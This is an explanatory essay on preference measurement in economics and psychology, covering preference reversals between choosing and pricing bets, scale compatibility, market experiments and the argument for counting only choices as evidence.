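# Whether choice should take priority over ratings and stated prices as the measure of preference

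## What it means to measure a preference by choice, price or rating

Economists, psychologists and public agencies often need to know what people want and how much they want it. They can offer a person two options and record which one the person takes, ask what an option is worth in money, or ask for a rating on a scale. Governments use the answers to value clean air and years of healthy life, and companies that train language models collect people's comparisons and ratings of the models' outputs. Standard economic theory assumes that these methods all measure the same preference, so it treats them as interchangeable. In practice they often produce different rankings, and researchers disagree about which to trust.

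One bet gives a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10, and another gives a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100. Their average payoffs are close, about $7.78 and $8.33. Most people choose to play the first, yet most also ask a higher price to sell the second. Researchers call this a preference reversal, which occurs when two ways of asking the same person or group produce opposite rankings. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted the pattern and produced it in 1971. Economists then tried to make it disappear and mostly failed, as Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995).

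### The ways of asking

A question's response mode is the form in which it asks for a preference. In a choice, a person picks one of two or more options offered together. A stated price is the most a person says they would pay for an option, or the least they would accept to give it up. In matching, the person fills in a missing value so that two options become equally good. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) gives an example in which a person says how likely a $750 prize would need to be to appeal as much as a one-in-ten chance of $2,500. Someone who cared only about average payoff would answer one in three. A rating is a score on a scale, usually for one option at a time.

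These measures overlap a little. A selling price is the amount of cash that a person considers equal in value to the bet, so pricing is a kind of matching, and Slovic uses "matching" broadly enough to include ratings. Prices and ratings are still worth separating, because they can rank options differently from each other as well as from choices. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people to rate the attractiveness of gambles and to name a buying price for each, and the two methods ranked the gambles differently.

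Choice also differs from pricing and rating in how the options are presented. A person who chooses sees them side by side, whereas a person who prices or rates usually sees one at a time. When a choice and a rating disagree, either this difference or the form of the answer could be responsible.

### Why equivalent questions should agree

Procedure invariance is the assumption that equivalent ways of asking yield the same order of preference. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman write in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) that models of rational choice take it for granted. A related assumption, description invariance, is that the order should not depend on how the researcher words the options.

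The usual analogy is weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on the two sides of a pan balance and see which side goes down, or weigh each on a sliding scale and compare the numbers. The pan balance resembles choice, and the sliding scale resembles matching or pricing. With weights the two procedures agree, and if they ever didn't, everyone would conclude that one of the instruments was broken. When measures of preference disagree, however, the person may have no definite preference to measure, and that possibility is a large part of why the subject is contentious.

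There is also a direct argument that a choice and a price have to agree. Call the likely bet H and the long shot L, and suppose a woman chooses H over L, then asks $7 for H and $20 for L. If her prices are what they purport to be, she finds $7 exactly as good as H, and $20 exactly as good as L. Write "≻" for "better than" and "~" for "as good as". Her answers then amount to

$7 ~ H ≻ L ~ $20 ≻ $7,

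where the last step only assumes that more money is better than less. She prefers $7 to itself, by way of a circle. Either her preferences really do run in circles (they are intransitive, in the jargon), or at least one of her answers does not mean what the theory takes it to mean, and she would not in fact treat the price she named as the bet's equal if someone offered her the two side by side. That second possibility is a failure of procedure invariance. The circle alone does not reveal which of the two has gone wrong, or whether the fault lies with the price or with the choice.

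### Order and size

A single choice gives ordinal information, meaning the order in which someone ranks the options. If someone takes the train when she could have taken the bus, she prefers the train, but the choice doesn't show whether she mildly favours it or detests buses. A price or a rating, such as $20 against $7 or 9 out of 10 against 4, also seems to show how far apart the two options are, which is cardinal information.

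Numbers can represent the order of items without representing the size of the differences between them. In the simplest case described by Rizza (2025) in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, a person ranks a finite set of items, and each item gets a number that reflects its place in the ranking. Three items numbered 3, 2 and 1 could equally well be numbered 1000, 2 and 1. Comparisons of averages, however, can depend on which numbers are chosen. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* retells an example in which two groups of three people give ratings on a five-point scale. One group answers 4, 4 and 4, the other 5, 4 and 1, and the averages are 4 and 3.33. If the five points are rescored as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200, which keeps their order, the averages become 100 and 101, and the second group comes out ahead. If people use the scale only to express an order, neither result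 is more correct than the other. To say that the first group's average is higher, one has to assume, without evidence from the raters, that the step from 4 to 5 is as big as the step from 3 to 4.

Mellers and colleagues varied both the response mode and the context, meaning the mix of good and poor gambles that people saw. Changing the response mode altered the order in which people ranked the gambles. Changing the mix affected the spacing of their judgments but had little effect on the order. So the size of a rating or price may partly reflect what else was on the list, even where the order stays the same.

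Choices can also measure the size of a preference, but this takes many choices and a theory to combine them. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Suppose a man ranks three holidays, with A the best and C the worst. A researcher offers him either B for certain or a gamble between A and C, and raises the chance of A until he has no preference between the two offers. If that happens at 80%, B sits 80% of the way up from C to A. This gives an interval scale, like Celsius, on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary but ratios of differences are meaningful. The scale holds only if his choices among gambles obey the theory's axioms, and it measures how he trades off chances, not directly how much he would enjoy the holidays.

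### Revealed preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how economists came to give priority to choice. Economists used to suppose that people seek pleasure and that amounts of pleasure explain their decisions, so "she prefers X to Y" meant that X gave her more pleasure. Around 1900 Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto objected. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure, and that social scientists should therefore confine themselves to comparisons. Preference then replaced pleasure as the basic notion. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen took the point further in 1934, though they still treated a preference as something in a person's mind.

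Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice, without reference to the mind, an approach that came to be called revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket *a* when she could also have afforded basket *b*, she reveals that she prefers *a* to *b*. If in another week she buys *b* although she could still afford *a*, no single strict ranking fits both purchases, and the theory rules this out. An economist can use the theory to draw conclusions about her welfare without asking her anything. Econlib's short biography *Paul Anthony Samuelson* says his goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left him or her better off. If prices change and she buys a different basket although she could still afford the old one, then by her own ranking she is at least as well off as before.

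The claim that choices are good evidence of preferences is weaker than the claim that preferences are nothing more than choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson in the stronger claim, and he may have given it up himself. Anyone who defines preference as choice cannot ask whether a choice between the bets fails to reflect a preference, and has to treat a conflicting selling price as a mistake or as an answer to some other question.

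Even the weaker claim requires information beyond the choice itself. A shop's records show that a customer bought an orange, but not what she considered and turned down. They also cover several weeks, during which her tastes may have changed. An experiment in which people choose between two bets avoids the first problem entirely and most of the second. This is one reason economists found preference reversals harder to dismiss than odd patterns in shopping data.

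### Incentives

Economists also trust choices because a choice can have consequences. A question is incentive-compatible if a truthful answer serves the respondent best. A choice between two bets is easy to make incentive-compatible by having the person play the bet they pick. If there are many such choices, the experimenter draws one at random at the end and the person plays the bet they picked in it, so they have a reason to answer truthfully each time.

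Honest prices are harder to get, since someone who expects to haggle has a reason to ask for too much. The standard method, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak introduced in 1964, removes the haggling. The seller of a bet names a minimum price, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the named price, the seller gets the amount offered, not the named price. Otherwise she keeps the bet and plays it. Suppose the bet is worth $7 to her. If she names $9 and the offer is $8, she misses the chance to sell a $7 bet for $8. If she names $5 and the offer is $6, she sells a $7 bet for $6. Naming $7 avoids both mistakes. This reasoning relies on some assumptions about how people evaluate gambles, and economists have used those assumptions to question whether experiments on preference reversals measured what a bet was worth to its owner.

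There is no obvious way to give people an incentive to rate accurately. Someone who rates a bet 6 when 8 would be more accurate faces no consequence, and it isn't clear what would make a rating accurate. Many economists consider this reason enough to discount ratings. But good incentives only remove a motive to misreport a preference, and can't give a preference to someone who doesn't have one. Preference reversals persisted in experiments that paid people for their decisions.

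### What "authoritative" can mean

To call one response authoritative might mean that it best predicts what the person will do later. Researchers can settle which response does by asking people in two ways and later checking which answers better matched what they did. Choice has an advantage when the later act is also a choice among a few options. It may well lose that advantage when the later act is to name a price, such as when deciding what offer to accept for a house, because whatever raised the stated price in the interview will probably raise it again.

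The word can also mean that the response least distorts a preference the person already has. This is harder to test, because nobody can observe that preference directly. Researchers look at stability instead, and choice is not obviously the most stable measure. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* examines the finding in its title, that the surrounding options influence people's choices more than the prices they are willing to pay. Stability is only weak evidence of accuracy, though, because a measure can be consistently wrong. It can also be misleading to say, as psychologists do, that people "overprice" long shots. Slovic points out that the label only describes the direction in which price and choice differ. It doesn't imply that the choice is the true preference and that all the bias is in the price.

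Finally, "authoritative" can mean that the response should count as the person's good, which a doctor, a government or software acting on their behalf ought to promote. No experiment can establish this without some view about what makes a life go well. Few philosophers think that well-being consists in satisfying just any preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although several defend more refined versions of the idea. Others look to experienced utility, how good or bad an outcome feels while a person lives through it, and contrast it with decision utility, the value that an observer infers from choices.

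A response can be a good measure for one purpose and a poor one for another. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday but says, whenever someone asks, that he wishes he didn't. His purchases are a better guide than his statements to what he will do next Friday, but it doesn't follow that a friend who cares about him should give him lottery tickets for his birthday. Either his purchases or his statements could reflect his standing preference, or he may have no settled preference about lottery tickets.

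### Three umpires

In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used a baseball joke to ask whether people have settled preferences, and Slovic opens his article with it. Three umpires describe how they call pitches. One calls them as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Tversky and Thaler distinguish three views of values. On the first, a value exists, like body temperature, and people perceive and report it as well as they can, possibly with some bias. It then makes sense to look for the most accurate measure, which might be choice. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Anyone paying attention should then give the same answer to equivalent questions, so a reversal looks like carelessness, which better incentives ought to correct. On the third, people commonly construct a preference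 while they answer, so there was nothing definite beforehand for the answer to distort. If the third view is right, it makes no sense to ask which response mode distorts the preference least, and only the questions about prediction and the person's good remain.

Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the constructive view best. Slovic agrees, but limits the view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, careers, surgical treatments and environments. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply from marketing research, argues that psychologists had taken this view too far, and that inherent preferences are everywhere and do much to determine what people choose. These positions may conflict less than they seem to, since a person can know that she takes her coffee without sugar and still have no idea what a wetland is worth to her.

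If people do construct some preferences on the spot, whoever asks the question influences the answer. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about medical consent. Doctors have moved towards laying out the options and leaving the decision to the patient, partly to respect the patient's autonomy and partly to avoid being accused of imposing a treatment. MacLean objects that a doctor who frames the options and draws out the answer is helping to make the preference, so she can't claim that she merely followed it.

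Researchers on these questions fall roughly into three camps. Many economists treat choice as the authoritative measure of preference, and Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economics should count no other kind of evidence. Many psychologists hold that no way of asking people for their preferences has priority over the others. A third group would overrule a choice when it conflicts with people's reports of their experience or with what they judge best after thinking it over.

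## Bets: people choose one and put a higher price on the other

Economists and psychologists first argued over the priority of choice in experiments on bets. Bets suit the purpose because an experimenter can describe one completely in a line, pay it out in cash, and ask about it in several ways within an hour. In 1968 Lichtenstein and Slovic noticed that people's choices between bets and their ratings of them depended mostly on the chances of winning and losing, whereas the prices they named depended mostly on the dollar amounts. This suggested that if one bet in a pair had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize, people should tend to choose the first but put a higher price on the second.

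### The first experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this on 173 male undergraduates. In one pair of bets, the likely bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are $3.95 and $3.94. Each student picked the bet he would rather play from every pair, spent about an hour on other work, and then named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, one at a time. Nobody played for money. The students chose the likely bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet.

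Indifference between the bets doesn't explain this. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, on a four-step scale from "slight" to "very strong". Their preference for the likely bet was just as strong when they later priced the other bet higher as when they priced the likely bet higher (3.10 against 3.06).

People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, and in this experiment the selling prices of the long shots were $3.56 above their average payoffs. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore asked another group for buying prices on 49 new pairs. This group priced the long shots at roughly their average payoff, and reversals became less common but didn't disappear. Oddly, standard utility theory requires a seller's price to agree with her choice but allows some reversals with buying prices, because paying for a bet changes what the buyer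 ends up with.

The last experiment tested 14 students one at a time and paid them their winnings. Each student made every choice three times. Before the final round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and urged him to change any that didn't reflect his real feelings. Prices came from the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which a random offer, here drawn with a roulette wheel, decides whether a seller gets cash or plays the bet. The experimenter explained why naming the bet's true worth was the best strategy, ran practice rounds, and then took three rounds of prices.

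| | People | Price asked for | Chose the likely bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second experiment | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third experiment | 14 | Selling, real money | 56% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of the choices of that bet.

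Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answers could produce the pattern. Their model assumes that each person has one true preference within a pair and sometimes misreports it when choosing or pricing. It has three unknowns: the probability *p* that someone truly prefers the likely bet, and an error rate for each task. To fit the data, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to lie between 0.27 and 0.32, but it can't exceed 0.25, so no values fit. The model comes closest to fitting when *p* is one half, where it predicts that the two kinds of mismatch between choice and price are equally common, whatever the error rates. In the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all answers.

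Eleven of the 14 students who played for money had reversed, and an experimenter then tried to talk them out of it, if necessary by describing a "money pump". The woman in the earlier example chose the likely bet but priced it at $7 and the long shot at $20. Someone could sell her the long shot for $20, let her swap it for the likely bet, which she prefers, and then buy that back for $7. She would be $13 poorer, and he would have both bets again and could repeat the trades. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the pump, while two refused. Lichtenstein and Slovic do not say in their paper whether the students who gave way changed their prices or their choices. One student explained that the long shot's worth to him had shifted when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something".

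In a follow-up on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same split between choosing and pricing among patrons, for unfavourable bets as well as favourable ones (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). In one pair that Slovic describes, the likely bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, at 25 cents a chip. The patrons chose the two about equally often, but about 88% put the higher price on the long shot. The figure was 87% among those who had chosen the likely bet, so a patron's choice gave almost no indication of which bet he would price higher.

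### Economists try to make it disappear

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that if people don't rank even two simple bets consistently, it is hard to see what economists are describing when they say that people choose what they most prefer. Their paper *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reported experiments meant to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they drew up thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, and designed the study around them. They paid people for their answers and let them declare a tie when choosing. They controlled for the order of the tasks, for bargaining habits that might inflate a selling price, and for income effects, meaning that someone who has already won money may play the next bet more boldly. Economists ran the sessions, because people might behave strangely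 when they know a psychologist is watching. The reversals remained. Grether and Plott found them to be more frequent with payment than without, although later work has questioned the measure behind that comparison.

Other researchers strengthened the incentives. Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average than the other. Robert Reilly put the cash on the desk in front of each person and increased the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott did, but acknowledged that there were still many and hoped that stronger incentives would eliminate them.

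A subtler objection was that the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure may not reveal what a bet is worth to someone. A person who names a price enters a larger gamble, in which she either receives a random offer or plays the bet. The argument that she should name the bet's true worth relies on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which holds that if she prefers A to B, she should also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. If she violates the axiom, the larger gamble can change how she values the bet, and her best answer may differ from the bet's worth. Charles Holt, and separately Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, showed in the 1980s that reversals could arise this way in people whose preferences weren't circular. On this account, the stated price doesn't reliably measure the bet's worth, so it can't contradict the choice.

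Two experiments changed the pricing procedure so that only which bet had the higher price mattered, not the size of the price, and nobody had to worry about offers. James Cox and Seth Epstein had people value both bets in a pair, play the one they valued more, and sell the other to the experimenter for a flat fee. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman told people that they would play either the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher, depending on which task a random draw selected. Collins and James (2015) note in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* that reversals appeared in both experiments. The pricing procedure may therefore add to the effect, but it can't be the whole cause.

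### The test with a sure sum

If the pricing procedure did not cause the reversals, two explanations remained. One was that preferences can be circular, so that a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Graham Loomes, Robert Sugden and others had built theories that allow this, and a person with such preferences could choose one bet and price the other higher without misreporting anything. The other was that people's preferences are not circular, but choosing and pricing produce different orderings. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to distinguish these explanations in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*.

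The researchers added a sure sum of money, X, to each pair of bets. People chose between the two bets, chose between each bet and X, and priced both bets. The researchers then picked out the 620 cases in which someone had chosen the likely bet over the long shot but had priced the long shot above X and the likely bet below X.

If X is $9, the woman's prices of $7 and $20 imply that she would choose the long shot over $9, and $9 over the likely bet. Her two choices between $9 and each bet can come out in four ways.

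| $9 or the likely bet? | $9 or the long shot? | What follows | Share of the 620 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $9 | She overpriced the long shot | 65.5% |
| Likely bet | $9 | She overpriced the long shot and underpriced the likely bet | 18.4% |
| $9 | Long shot | Her choices run in a circle | 10.0% |
| Likely bet | Long shot | She underpriced the likely bet | 6.1% |

Her preferences are circular because she takes the long shot over $9, $9 over the likely bet, and the likely bet over the long shot. Such circles would have made up 25% of the cases if people had settled the two extra choices by tossing a coin. They made up 10%, so circular preferences explain few reversals at best. In nearly 84% of the cases, people priced the long shot above X but then chose X over the long shot.

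The test can classify only reversals in which the prices fell on either side of an amount fixed in advance. But Slovic reports that a study by Raphael Bostic, Richard Herrnstein and Duncan Luce supported the same conclusions with a somewhat different method.

### Why long shots fetch high prices

Lichtenstein and Slovic originally proposed that a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward for the bet's other features. The adjustment tends to be rough. Some students subtracted a constant, and others multiplied the prize by the chance of winning and ignored the possible loss. A $4 prize that is 99% certain needs hardly any adjustment, so a rough one causes little error, but a $16 prize at 33% needs a large one, and people adjust too little and price the bet too high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

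This explanation later became part of a broader one, scale compatibility, in which a feature of an option counts for more when it comes in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so prizes weigh more heavily when people set a price than when they choose. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, suggest two reasons. Translating a probability into dollars takes extra mental work, which adds error and may reduce the probability's influence, and a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts in the bet.

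They tested the idea first on predictions. Seventy-seven Stanford students saw twelve large companies, each with its 1986 market value in billions of dollars and its 1987 rank by profit. Half of the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and half predicted its rank by market value. For pairs in which one company had the higher past value and the other the better profit rank, the students who answered in dollars put the company with the higher past value ahead 72% of the time, compared with 39% for those who answered in ranks. For example, the dollar predictions put Chevron ahead of Dow Chemical, and the rank predictions put it behind. The rank predictions were right about that pair, since Dow's actual market value in 1987 was $16.9 billion and Chevron's was $16.2 billion. With bets, no later figure shows which ordering was right, so the same disagreement is much harder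 to settle.

For bets, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman wrote the hypothesis as a weighting model. Let a bet offer a chance P of winning an amount X, and nothing otherwise. When people choose, they favour the bet with the higher value of

log P + *a* log X,

and when they name prices, the bet with the higher value of

log P + *b* log X.

Here *a* is the weight on money, relative to probability, when people choose, and *b* is that weight when they set prices. Scale compatibility implies that *b* is larger than *a*.

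Take a likely bet with a 0.97 chance of $4 and a long shot with a 0.31 chance of $16. The likely bet wins as long as the weight on money is below a threshold:

log(0.97 / 0.31) ÷ log(16 / 4) ≈ 0.82.

A bet's score is its chance of winning multiplied by the prize raised to the power of the weight a person gives the prize. The long shot scores higher than the likely bet when that weight is above 0.82. Suppose a man's weight is 0.7 when he chooses and 1.0 when he prices. When he chooses, the likely bet scores 0.97 × 4^0.7 ≈ 2.56 and the long shot scores 0.31 × 16^0.7 ≈ 2.16, so he picks the likely bet. When he prices, the scores are 3.88 and 4.96, so he puts the higher price on the long shot.

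The model also reproduces the lopsided result of the test with the sure sum. At a weight of 0.7, he would find about $3.00 in cash as good as the long shot in a direct choice, but he prices the long shot at $4.96. For the likely bet, the two figures are $3.83 and $3.88. So he overprices the long shot by almost $2 and the likely bet by 5 cents. If he has to choose between $4.50 and each bet, he will take the money both times, which is the most common pattern in the table above. In general, the overpricing depends on the chance of winning and is about 20 times larger at a chance of 0.1 than at 0.9.

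Each pair of bets has its own threshold, so the researchers could estimate a person's weights from which side of each threshold his choices and prices fell on. Among 179 people, 87% gave money more weight when pricing than when choosing. David Schkade and Eric Johnson found signs of the same difference in what people look at, using software that recorded how long people viewed the chances and the prizes. People who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the prizes when pricing than when choosing, while people who didn't reverse showed little difference.

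Mellers and colleagues found their data inconsistent with this family of models and proposed instead that people give chances and prizes the same subjective values in every task but combine them by different rules. People multiplied the two when setting prices and, under certain conditions, added them when giving ratings. On this account, the rule changes between tasks rather than the weight given to chances or prizes.

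### Is the price the mistake?

The word "overpriced" doesn't establish that people prefer the likely bet and make a mistake when they price the long shot, because Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman judged prices against choices. Someone who trusted prices could read the same table as evidence that people shy away from a long shot when they see it next to cash. The small number of circles is also weak evidence for trusting choices over prices. It shows that choices are mostly consistent with each other, but prices always are, because any three numbers can be put in order.

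The price does seem to be at fault in one respect, because it predicts choices badly. A minimum selling price is a statement about which offers the seller would accept. The woman who asks $20 for the long shot has said that she would refuse $9 for it, but she takes the $9 when someone offers it. Anyone who wants to know which cash offers she will accept should therefore ask her to choose. Her choice still doesn't settle whether taking the $9 was what she really wanted, or whether it was good for her.

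Choices are distorted too. In the second of the 1971 experiments, the long shot's prize ranged from 1.3 to 100 times the likely bet's, and this ratio had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with how many students chose the likely bet. Choices depended instead on the difference in possible losses, which had no effect on how people priced one bet relative to the other. People seem to neglect prizes when choosing, just as they may neglect losses when pricing.

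Slovic and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they asked 200 students about the same bets in four ways. The students chose between bets, priced each bet, filled in a missing prize that would make two bets equally good, or filled in a missing chance. The likely bet came out ahead in 76% of choices, 73% of the answers that filled in a chance, 47% of those that filled in a prize, and 37% of prices. Under compatibility, filling in a chance should give chances extra weight, and filling in a prize should give prizes extra weight. Choosing involves no scale, so if compatibility were the only cause, the figure for choice should lie between those two. Instead it was about the same as the figure for filling in a chance. The researchers concluded that something else was favouring the likely bet in choices. They proposed the prominence effect, the tendency to give more weight to the more important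 attribute when choosing than when matching one option to another. If so, part of the gap between choice and price comes from the choice.

The evidence in favour of choice comes largely from experiments that change something that should be irrelevant and compare how much choices and prices shift. When Slovic and colleagues replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and a trip to Hawaii, students chose the likely bet about as often as before (66%, against 63% for cash). The share who priced the likely bet higher rose from 33% to 54%, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. When they multiplied the cash prizes by 25, the share choosing the likely bet rose from 71% to 80%, while the share pricing it higher rose from 29% to 56%. Both times prices shifted more than choices, and the share pricing the likely bet higher moved closer to the share choosing it.

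Evidence from delayed payments supports choice, because ratings agreed with choices much more often than prices did. In one pair, the options were $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. Across four such pairs, 169 students chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put the higher price on it only 25% of the time, and 52% of the response patterns were reversals. Presentation could explain this, since people see options together when they choose and one at a time when they price. To test that, the researchers asked 184 other students to choose, and then to rate each payment by itself on a scale from 0 to 20. These students chose the earlier payment 75% of the time and gave it the higher rating 76% of the time, with reversals in only 11% of patterns. The reversals in the first group evidently came from asking for prices in dollars, not from showing the options one at a time.

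Choices and ratings agree with each other and not with prices, but that doesn't prove they are right. Ratings of bets, like choices, depend heavily on the chances of winning, so at least for bets the two could agree because they share a bias. And if people rate bets by adding the appeal of the prize to the appeal of the odds, as Mellers and colleagues suggest, a large prize improves a bet's rating by the same amount whether the chance of winning it is good or negligible. That is a reason to doubt that ratings can settle the disagreement between choices and prices. With the delayed payments, someone who takes the $1,600 gives up a return of about 13.6% a year, so many financial advisers would agree with the ranking that prices give.

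### Repetition and markets

Laboratory subjects usually answer each question once or a few times. Many economists think that preferences settle only with practice, as people see the consequences of their answers. If so, the answers people give after practice should carry more weight than their first ones. Reversals still occurred when Peter Knez and Vernon Smith let people trade bets in an experimental market, and when Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran the money pump on people whose answers were inconsistent.

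Repeating the market reduced reversals more. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people bid in repeated second-price auctions and told them the result immediately after each round. In these auctions, the winner trades at the runner-up's price, so people do best by bidding what the bet is worth to them. In the first round the usual reversals appeared, whether or not people were playing for money. After five rounds, people's bids were generally consistent with their choices, and the remaining reversals ran about equally in both directions, as they would if they were mistakes.

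This result is the strongest evidence that choice is the better measure, because people appear to learn. They start with a bad price, discover what it costs them, and end up with prices that match their choices. But people who worked alone with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure started from similar results and had not reached the same ones by the fifth round. So practice wasn't enough, and something about the auction mattered. It may have been the penalty for bad bids, which is obvious in a competitive market, or it may have been seeing other people's prices. In repeated auctions, sellers' asking prices tend to fall and buyers' bids tend to rise. If bidders are moving towards the going price, an inflated price for a long shot will shrink even if nobody has learned anything about what the bet is worth to them.

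Slovic attributes the success of such studies to repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Such penalties encourage people to make their choices and prices agree, which they can do by changing either one. People changed their bids, which is some evidence for giving choice priority. But an auction puts pressure on bids, and people who had to defend a choice every round might find the choice easier to change.

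Collins and James found a way to reduce reversals without a market. They changed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure so that people answered with a probability instead of a dollar price. Suppose a woman starts with $5, and the experimenter describes a bet that pays $16 or nothing without giving the chance of winning. She names the lowest chance at which she would swap her $5 for the bet. A random draw then sets the real chance. If it is higher than the one she named, she gets the bet, and otherwise she keeps the money. The incentives are the same as in the original procedure. People reversed less often with this version than with the usual one, as expected from scale compatibility.

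Collins and James tried to explain the remaining reversals by random error, which Lichtenstein and Slovic had rejected as a full explanation. The 1971 model assumed the same error rate for every bet. In Pavlo Blavatskyy's newer model, the chance that someone misstates a preference depends on the sizes of the prizes and probabilities, so errors needn't cancel out. Collins and James found that this model could explain the reversals between probability answers and choices.

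They also estimated each person's attitude to risk separately from each procedure, and the estimates were uncorrelated. However, people who were erratic under one procedure tended to be erratic under the others. These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to find the true preference by picking the right procedure, choice included, because they show little sign of a stable attitude to risk for the procedures to measure.

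Collins and James checked for plain mistakes within each procedure, such as valuing a bet above one that is better in every respect, and found that people could make more of these mistakes while reversing less often. They concluded that reducing reversals requires only a pricing method that matches people's choices more closely, even if the people using it are no more rational.

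## The proposal to count only choices

Almost everyone who argued about the bets treated the stated prices as evidence of something, even if only of how people set prices. Some economists would rather exclude such evidence. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argue that economists should test their theories only against what people choose. By "mindless" they mean an economics that makes no claims about what goes on in people's heads. They were writing against neuroeconomics, which uses brain scans and similar measurements to study economic decisions, and against behavioural economists who judge people's welfare by some standard other than their choices. The economics blog Noahpinion (2015) pointed out that Gul and Pesendorfer don't deny that psychology and neuroscience can be useful to economists. They accept both as sources of ideas for models, but not as ways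 of testing them.

### The argument step by step

The argument has seven steps.

1. Economic models are only about what people choose. Terms such as "utility" and "belief" are devices for describing choices.
2. Evidence can confirm or refute a model only if it bears on what the model is about.
3. So ratings, interviews and brain scans can neither confirm nor refute an economic model.
4. If two models predict different choices, choices can decide between them. If they predict the same choices, economists have no interest in deciding.
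5. So economists never need any evidence except choices.
6. To call x better for a person than y is to say that she would choose x over y, given the opportunity.
7. So only choices bear on how well off she is.

The first five steps concern testing theories, and the last two concern welfare. The definition of welfare in step 6 doesn't follow from the earlier steps, since someone could agree that economists should study only choices and still think that people sometimes choose badly. Gul and Pesendorfer present the definition as the word's meaning in standard economics. They write that welfare "is defined to be synonymous with choice behavior" (quoted in Schipper 2009, *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*).

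Under the rule of counting only choices, a selling price backed by real money counts as much as a choice between two bets, because naming a price under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure amounts to choosing among gambles. A theory therefore has to account for both. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment nobody played for money, so the students' "choices" were only answers to a question and would count for no more than ratings. The rule excludes ratings and everything hypothetical, but preference reversals remain because they also occur with real money.

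### Testing theories

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Even if economic models are only about choices, any useful model covers choices that nobody has made yet, and whatever helps to predict those choices is evidence about the model. In the same way, a barometer reading is evidence about a forecast of rain.

Gul and Pesendorfer had complained that advocates of neuroeconomics had no example of learning a feature of someone's choices, such as her attitude to risk, from a brain scan. In *The case for mindful economics*, the economist Colin Camerer answers with a study he did with Ming Hsu and others on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. The researchers estimated from people's choices how strongly each of them disliked such bets, and found that people who disliked them less had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the brain. They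 then extended the trend to zero activity to predict how patients with damage to that region would choose. They predicted a value of 0.85 on their scale, and the patients' choices later gave 0.82.

One close match between two numbers is weak evidence that brain scans are generally useful, and Camerer describes another result, on predicting what shoppers buy, as only a modest improvement on asking them. Gul and Pesendorfer could also correctly point out that the patients' choices settled whether the prediction was right. But the researchers had learned something about those choices before anyone made them, and that is enough to refute the claim that such data can't bear on a model of choice. Camerer adds that a company or regulator forecasting demand for a new kind of product has no past choices of that product to go on, and has to use something else.

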